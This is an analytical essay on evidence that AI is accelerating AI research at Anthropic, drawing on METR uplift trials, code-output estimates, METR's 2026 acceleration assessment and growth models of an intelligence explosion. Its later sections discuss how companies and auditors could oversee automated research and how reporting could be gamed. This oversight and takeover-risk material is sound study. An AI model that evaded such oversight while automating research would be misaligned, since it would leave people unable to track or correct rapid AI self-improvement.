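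METR started collecting data on newer tools in August 2025, but the results were unreliable and METR had to change the experiment's design. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which biases a trial of this kind. For example, a developer might have ten one-hour tasks, where AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the other five. AI would cut the total from ten hours to seven and a half. But if the developer leaves out the first five tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will show no benefit.

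A newer design avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to achieve what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

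This is the gain from one model to the next, not the speedup over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. A computer can also check success at this task in minutes, so the result may not apply to choosing a research direction.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains in surveys. In late 2025, heavy users of its AI tools reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. In a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. In a March 2026 survey, the median was 4x. If staff overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the true median was about 2.7x. But Anthropic's staff had much more practice with AI tools than those developers, so their error could have been smaller.

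METR (2026) also criticised a survey about the use of Claude that Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

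### Eight times as much code

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's impressions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the daily amount of code that each of the company's engineers merged was eight times as large between April and June 2026 as it had been in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

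In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work, and that sigma, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1. Then

uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

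The true sigma is unknown, but Kwa found that it hardly affects the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough code and spend their time on other things, so they would produce eight times as much only if AI made coding enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up would produce the same increase.

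| Sigma | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate is this stable only because 8 is close to e², or 7.4, where the effects of changing sigma almost cancel. The table also rules out very low values of sigma, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. If sigma were 0, they could not have produced more than twice as much code as before, however fast AI made them.

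A bigger uncertainty is how much the extra code is worth. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

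However, longer code probably can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so its code would have had to become much wordier within six months to account for the rise.

People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of it is worthless, useful code has increased only 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6. But AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone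 is about 2.5.

To convert uplift into faster research, Kwa uses a formula proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

An uplift of 2.83 then makes software progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

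### Choosing the right experiments

Anthropic also said in April that AI was mainly speeding up engineering, not research judgement. Its own tests show the difference. In one, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

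Progress on judgement was slower. Anthropic showed its models research sessions that stopped just before the researcher made a mistake. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher did 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because the researcher went wrong in every session, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

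Better judgement could matter more than faster coding because it would let researchers learn more from the same scarce chips. Suppose a model chose experiments so well that researchers learned twice as much from each one. In Greenblatt's formula, this is equivalent to doubling research compute, so it would speed up software progress by about 37%. The gain would be smaller if researchers didn't always follow the model's choices.

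### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

Uplift can't show how fast capability is improving, so METR measured progress directly. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

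METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Calculation | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
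| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An acceleration factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier pace. METR limits this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks cover best.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the team's estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included models that Anthropic's staff were already using but the public had never seen. With only the public models, the data could also fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no change in the pace before or after. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

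METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may train their models more closely for benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Even if the 1.9 figure were accurate, it wouldn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining. A company whose progress doubled in speed once and then stayed at the new pace could have the same average over the year.

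METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has risen by 90%, AI's share of that rise is 72 percentage points, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

Outsiders can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the main reasons for the 80%. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to say when redactions affected its conclusions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Releasing that evidence might therefore not settle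 the question.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research. AI's automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

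Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2x plausible.

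METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from data in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

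In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so the announcement doesn't establish that the pace had already doubled. METR's measurement is also too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

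### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the researcher speedup by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve algorithms, and their work doesn't make training compute grow any faster. Suppose algorithms used to provide 60% of the growth in effective compute and training compute the other 40%. If the total doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve

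(2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 2.7 times as fast

Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows as before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

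That was enough to double the pace at first. But faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so staying at the new pace takes more and more labour. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. Cotra thinks that after several months at the new pace, the uplift may need to be about 10. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12.

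A tenfold uplift here means each researcher can do ten days' work in a day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because they would duplicate one another's work and need time to coordinate. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up no matter how many people it hired.

The agreement with staff reports is encouraging but not very strong evidence. If staff still overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, their reports imply an uplift of 8. Squaring also magnifies any error in the acceleration factor. If the true factor is 1.4, as METR found when it included other developers' models, algorithms need to improve only 1.7 times as fast, and the required uplift is 2.8 before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the code data is close, though it covers an earlier period and counts only the help from coding agents.

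### The case for a smaller effect from AI

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not research compute, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, extra chips for experiments become more valuable, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to provide them. Tadepalli quotes a staff member who describes being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work.

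Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and Anthropic responds by increasing research compute K-fold as well. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress then becomes

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast

Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55% of this increase and research compute contributes 45%. Tadepalli divides METR's 80% in the same proportions, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained. On METR's main estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to only about 1.4 times its old level.

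Extra research compute also sharply reduces the uplift that Cotra's method requires. The table again assumes that algorithms used to provide 60% of the growth in effective compute. It leaves out the extra labour needed as discoveries get harder, and treats AI as the original cause of the whole acceleration.

| Acceleration factor | Speed-up in algorithms | Uplift needed if research compute grows as before | Uplift needed if research compute rises with uplift |
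|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 2.9 | 4.2 | 17 | 4.2 |

The third column weights labour and compute equally, as Cotra does. The last column doesn't depend on the weights, as long as they add up to 1. An acceleration factor of 1.9 is therefore compatible with an uplift of 6 or 2.5, depending on how many extra experiments Anthropic ran.

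Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the same. In practice, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers, and each extra chip may cost more than the last. AI's share would return to 80% if this cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal increase in compute after a year. Tadepalli finds the second case very unlikely. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

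Figures on total spending don't settle this. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Steady fourfold annual growth wouldn't explain why progress became faster. Compute could explain the change only if research compute grew faster than it used to, either because total spending accelerated or because research received a larger share.

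The disagreement is partly about what it means for AI to cause something. If the extra experiments were worth running only because of AI, METR could reasonably credit AI with their results. But a software intelligence explosion has to take place on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for judging whether one is likely, because it separates what AI does by itself from what it does with more chips.

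Another objection is that Anthropic may train its models more heavily for the benchmarks in its own index, which would make them look better there than in Epoch AI's independent tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, raises this possibility and describes the technology writer Ramez Naam's attempt to convert that model's score to the public scale, using a version of Claude Opus as the point of comparison. The analysis also suggests that Mythos Preview may have used unusually large amounts of compute, in which case progress could slow again with later models.

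A fixed difference between the two scales wouldn't change the acceleration factor. If Anthropic's index gave every Claude model three points too many, the scores would still rise at the right speed. Naam's objection works only if the gap has grown, for example from one point in 2025 to six in 2026, which would add five points of progress that never happened. His objection also predates METR's assessment. METR's access to other internal evidence makes an error in the index less likely to explain the whole acceleration, but readers can't tell how much less likely while that evidence is redacted.

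### What this implies for an explosion

According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether AI has already sped up research is a separate question from whether the acceleration will compound. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) addresses the second question by dividing the feedback loop into three stages and considering what METR's evidence implies for each.

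At the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than before, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. Still, it may not be strong enough. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which set r to 1, required each index point to raise total research effort by about 15%. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year and each doubling adds 4.5 points, two years of progress is about 30 points. A rise from no uplift to tenfold uplift over those 30 points makes researchers about 8% more productive per point. That figure is an average, though, and the rapid growth in code output suggests that the latest points have raised productivity more than the earlier ones.

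More labour then has to produce more research effort, even though experiments also need chips. Davidson makes only a small change here. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless by itself. But the doubling doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. It also doesn't show what would happen if companies could no longer increase the size of their training runs, since some algorithms help only at larger scales. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

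Finally, greater research effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks this stage is slightly stronger than before, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress becoming easier rather than from more effort. People who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour should revise their view of this stage the most, because if progress sped up without much more effort, each unit of effort must have achieved more than they thought.

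Davidson allows an exception if other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster. Ten days later, Tadepalli argued that experiment compute did. If so, METR's result requires much less change at any of the three stages.

Davidson concludes that accelerating progress is now more likely but "could still go either way". The evidence is stronger that AI will soon take over AI research, because AI is already contributing more and improving faster than Davidson expected. Full automation could make progress much faster than it is today, even if the feedback were too weak to keep raising the pace.

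## Which observations would tell the models apart?

If the feedback is only slightly stronger than the minimum needed to produce a singularity, growth can look like an ordinary exponential for years. Waiting for more data may therefore not soon reveal whether the acceleration will compound.

### Two curves that start alike

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a rate that would double them in a year. One keeps that rate. The other follows dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1.1. After t years their values are

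exponential: A = 2^t

accelerating: A = (1 − 0.0693t)^(−10)

The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 14.4 years. (The earlier table gave 14.9 years because it assumed that the first doubling takes exactly a year. Here it takes slightly less.)

| Years | Exponential | Accelerating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.45 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 25.7 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 64 | 216 | 3.4 |
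| 8 | 256 | 3,250 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 135,000 | 132 |

Current measures are too imprecise to detect the early differences. Tadepalli notes that METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The true growth rate could therefore be 22% higher or 19% lower. With the same uncertainty about its growth rate, a forecast of the exponential would range from 9.5 to 30 after four years. The accelerating curve is at 25.7 by then and stays within the forecast range until about the fifth year.

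In practice, the starting rate is also unknown, which makes the curves harder to tell apart. An exponential that starts 6% lower and doubles every 10.3 months stays within about 7% of the accelerating curve for all four years. By comparison, METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Testing more models would average out random errors, but not a flaw in the test that affects every model.

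Strong feedback is much easier to detect. With p = 1.5 and the same starting rate, A would reach 10.6 after two years instead of 4, and would become infinite in less than three years. A short record can therefore rule out strong feedback even when it can't rule out weak feedback.

### Other reasons for a rising curve

Even a clear upward bend could have causes other than AI improving AI. When Mythos Preview appeared, it seemed to represent six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. The first was that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. The second was that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute. The third was that the model had learned general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks, and the fourth was that AI had made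 Anthropic's research three times as fast. Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because even the uplift that staff reported was too small to support the fourth.

A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first. The table is for a hypothetical index that rose by one point a month and then gained 12 points in six months. It gives the average pace since the change as a multiple of the old pace.

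| What happened | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 6 points, then the old pace | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| The pace doubled once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The pace keeps rising steadily | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An acceleration factor of 2 measured over six months fits all three rows. A second measurement a year later would be far more informative than a more precise version of the first.

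More chips or faster hiring can also make the curve steeper. Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If a company increases its training compute eightfold one year instead of fourfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and progress on a logarithmic scale is 28% faster with no extra improvement in algorithms. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months, so progress from that source would soon slow again.

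The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rate of every part is constant. Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company with 95% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and another with 5% grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third. The growth rate of an average across companies, or across tasks that improve at different speeds, can rise in the same way.

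Changes in the measure itself are harder to spot. Todd's best guess was that Mythos Preview looked less impressive on Epoch AI's scale because Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks. A reader replied that the scores on both scales came from Anthropic's data, so they couldn't serve as independent tests of the acceleration. Running the same models on both complete sets of benchmarks would be a better test than converting scores.

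### Did the trend bend in 2024?

Todd reports that Epoch AI believes its index has followed a faster trend since early 2024. METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2023. The 95% interval for their doubling time is 162 to 223 days for 2019–2025 and 107 to 161 days since 2023. The two intervals narrowly fail to overlap, but this is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems, because both estimates include the models released since 2023.

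If the bend is real, AI's help with research is very unlikely to have caused it, because more than a year later the developers in METR's first trial were still slower with AI than without it. Reasoning models are a likelier cause, but OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, after Epoch's date for the bend. Either the bend came a little later than that date or something else started it. Heavier training for benchmark-like tasks is another possible cause, and would fit the lack of a bend on WeirdML.

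Time horizons could accelerate even without feedback if, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argued, longer tasks need few new skills. A reader of Todd's article doubted that claim, because a junior programmer who can handle weeks of work isn't necessarily ready to lead a project for years.

The dispute affects how to read the measurements from 2026. A bend in 2024 would show that capability can accelerate for reasons other than AI research by AI, so a second bend isn't evidence of feedback until those reasons are ruled out. The 2024 bend would also affect the baseline, because METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024, which was already fast by earlier standards. Suppose the pace rose by half in 2024 and then by a factor of 1.9 after October 2025. The three successive paces would be 1, 1.5 and 2.85. A smooth curve through them would look like a hyperbola, even though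 the two rises could have unrelated causes.

### Predictions that differ

A better test changes one input and holds the others constant. If AI researchers did all the work on a fixed stock of chips, we could infer r from the time between doublings of algorithmic efficiency. With an r of 1.2 and no duplicated work, successive doublings that began at 12 months would take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months. With an r of 0.8, they would take 12, 14.3 and 17 months. If the best algorithms work better only in larger training runs, progress would slow even when estimates from past data put r above 1.

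A company could run this test on part of its computing before it automated everything, but the results would come slowly, whereas after full automation they would come very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that with r between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. The models therefore differ most after full automation, when there would be the least time to act on the results.

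Another test is to give research teams more labour without more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of each to different teams. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

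The managers' answers might not help much. The table uses the earlier formula for research effort, with equal weights, to show what adding labour would achieve if experiment compute stayed the same.

| Sigma | Effort with twice the labour | With 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Doubling the labour could show that sigma isn't zero, but only very precise answers would distinguish 0.5, which puts a ceiling on progress, from 2.58, which doesn't. A tenfold increase would separate the two values clearly. Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment would be hard, but a company can run the test with ten times as many AI agents, as long as it gives them no extra compute for experiments.

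Ho and Whitfill made the case for such tests in 2025, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, before AI agents did much of the research. The agents have since made the tests more practical. A company could also test whether small experiments predict what will work in large training runs by ranking twenty ideas in small runs and then trying them all at a much larger scale. If the ranking held up, a shortage of compute for large experiments would matter less.

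Researchers can also track the length of each round of improvement. In Ord's model, a singularity remains possible if rounds keep getting shorter, but a fixed minimum length rules one out, however large the gains. Release dates are a poor guide to the length of a round. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview about two months after that, but a company can train several models at once or release a refined version of an old one. A useful record would show when each training run began and ended, and when the company's researchers started using the resulting model.

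Models also differ on how much faster people must work to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three answers. Anthropic thought it would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40x, about ten times what its staff reported. The AI Futures Project's model implied about 8x, and Redwood's own guess was about 5x. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, a tenfold uplift would make progress 1.5, 2.2 or 2.7 times as fast under these three answers. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x still plausible, which is compatible with all three. To choose between them, researchers would need a trustworthy figure for uplift and a narrower range for the acceleration, both from the same months.

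None of this directly tests whether AI is getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of producing them stays the same. One way to check would be to give successive models the same starting program and budget, and compare how much each improves the program. METR's pilot with a fixed research task is close to this, though people did the work with AI's help.

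### The most valuable missing number

Some measurements would reduce the uncertainty far more than others. In a sensitivity analysis, Tadepalli calculates how much of the variation in simulated outcomes would remain, on average, if the true value of one input were known.

Growth in algorithmic efficiency accounts for 45% of the variation and the other five inputs together account for 24%, so the remaining 31% comes from the way efficiency combines with them. Of the five, growth in research input matters most, at 11%, and each of the others accounts for 2% or less. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

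This ranking partly reflects the ranges Tadepalli assumed. The range for efficiency growth spans a factor of almost five, and the range for research input a factor of less than two, so efficiency had more room to change the outcome. The analysis also can't rank anything the model leaves out, such as experiment compute. And the two main inputs cover different periods. The efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures mostly start in late 2022. Still, efficiency growth is a sensible place to start because published estimates of it disagree so much.

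Companies would need to report efficiency at several scales, however, because the gain from a new algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTMs in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times the compute. Figures at several scales would let modellers separate the gains available on a fixed stock of chips from those that depend on larger runs.

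### What companies could report

Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how companies divide their research spending. If a company spends efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Research effort then grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their budget shares.

No company publishes how much it spends on running AI researchers, and estimates of r depend heavily on that figure. Suppose efficiency, human staff and experiment compute all triple in a year, while the compute used to run AI researchers grows 100-fold. If AI researchers account for 5% of spending, research effort grows at 0.95 × ln 3 + 0.05 × ln 100 = 1.27, and r is 0.86. If they account for 20%, r is 0.61. A company's budget would show how much it believes AI researchers are worth, though it may have misjudged this and be spending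 the wrong amount on them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics, many of them about how well people can oversee automated research. The table lists five that are relevant to the growth models.

| Metric | What it could show | What could mislead | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | How fast efficiency grows | Larger training runs may explain part of the gain | Low to moderate |
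| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | The choice of tasks can favour one kind of team | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Software misses thinking away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Whether companies still need people | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy | Moderate to high |
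| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps to choose the direction of research | Staff may play down AI's role | High |

Headcount could be a misleading measure of progress toward full automation. Researchers may become more valuable just before full automation, because each one directs more AI labour, so a company might keep hiring more of them until it no longer needs them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

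Anthropic has come closest to measuring automation directly. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. To estimate how much research AI performs, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it.

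A record like this could replace one of Tadepalli's weakest assumptions, that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. But Tadepalli couldn't use it because Anthropic published only totals, not the list of tasks or the ratings. The automated share also depends on when the weights are set. Suppose AI completely takes over tasks that used to fill half of the staff's time. With the old weights, the automated share is 50%. If the company recalculates the weights from how its staff spend their time now, those tasks get zero weight and the automated share falls to zero.

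Progress can also look larger or smaller depending on whether a company reports the share of work done by AI or the share left for people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, a 26-fold increase. Over the same period, the share that still needed closer human involvement fell by only about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. The second figure is the relevant one in Tadepalli's model, because the limit on research there depends on what remains for people.

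### Secrecy and gaming

Much of the evidence exists only inside the companies, because they use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them. They also have good commercial reasons to keep it private. A competitor could learn which methods work from a breakdown of research spending, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions of METR's report. Outside tests can't fully make up for the missing evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

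Voluntary reporting also creates bias. Suppose five companies have acceleration factors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, which average 1.36. If only the two fastest publish their results, to impress investors or recruits, the published figures average 1.75. A company might instead understate its figure if a high one would trigger safety requirements or new regulation.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals protect trade secrets, but they can accelerate just because the fastest company's share is growing, as the revenue figures show. Independent auditors with access to each company's records could check whether this is happening. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Readers would still have to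 trust the auditors' judgement about evidence they can't see, but two teams that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one.

Some evidence is public whatever the companies do. Todd watches the rental price of AI chips, which should rise if each chip can run more valuable AI workers. The price had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Ordinary customers' demand for coding agents could explain that rise just as well as faster research could, so chip prices can support other evidence but are not enough to establish a feedback loop by themselves.

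Proposals to slow AI development could produce better data as a side effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. Companies would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%.

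Such a cut would also test for compute bottlenecks. If research labour stayed the same, research effort under the equal-weights formula would fall to 30% of its old level with a sigma of 0, to 46% with 0.5, and to 61% with 2.58. In practice labour would fall too, since some of that compute runs AI researchers. The auditor would need to record the compute used to run them separately from the compute used for experiments.

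Once companies face a limit, however, they have a reason to label capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to prevent this. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That is a reasonable choice for a limit, but a modeller who used the same figures to estimate r would be counting work that doesn't improve AI. If that work grew more slowly than real capability research, measured research input would grow more slowly than actual input, and the estimate of r would be too high.
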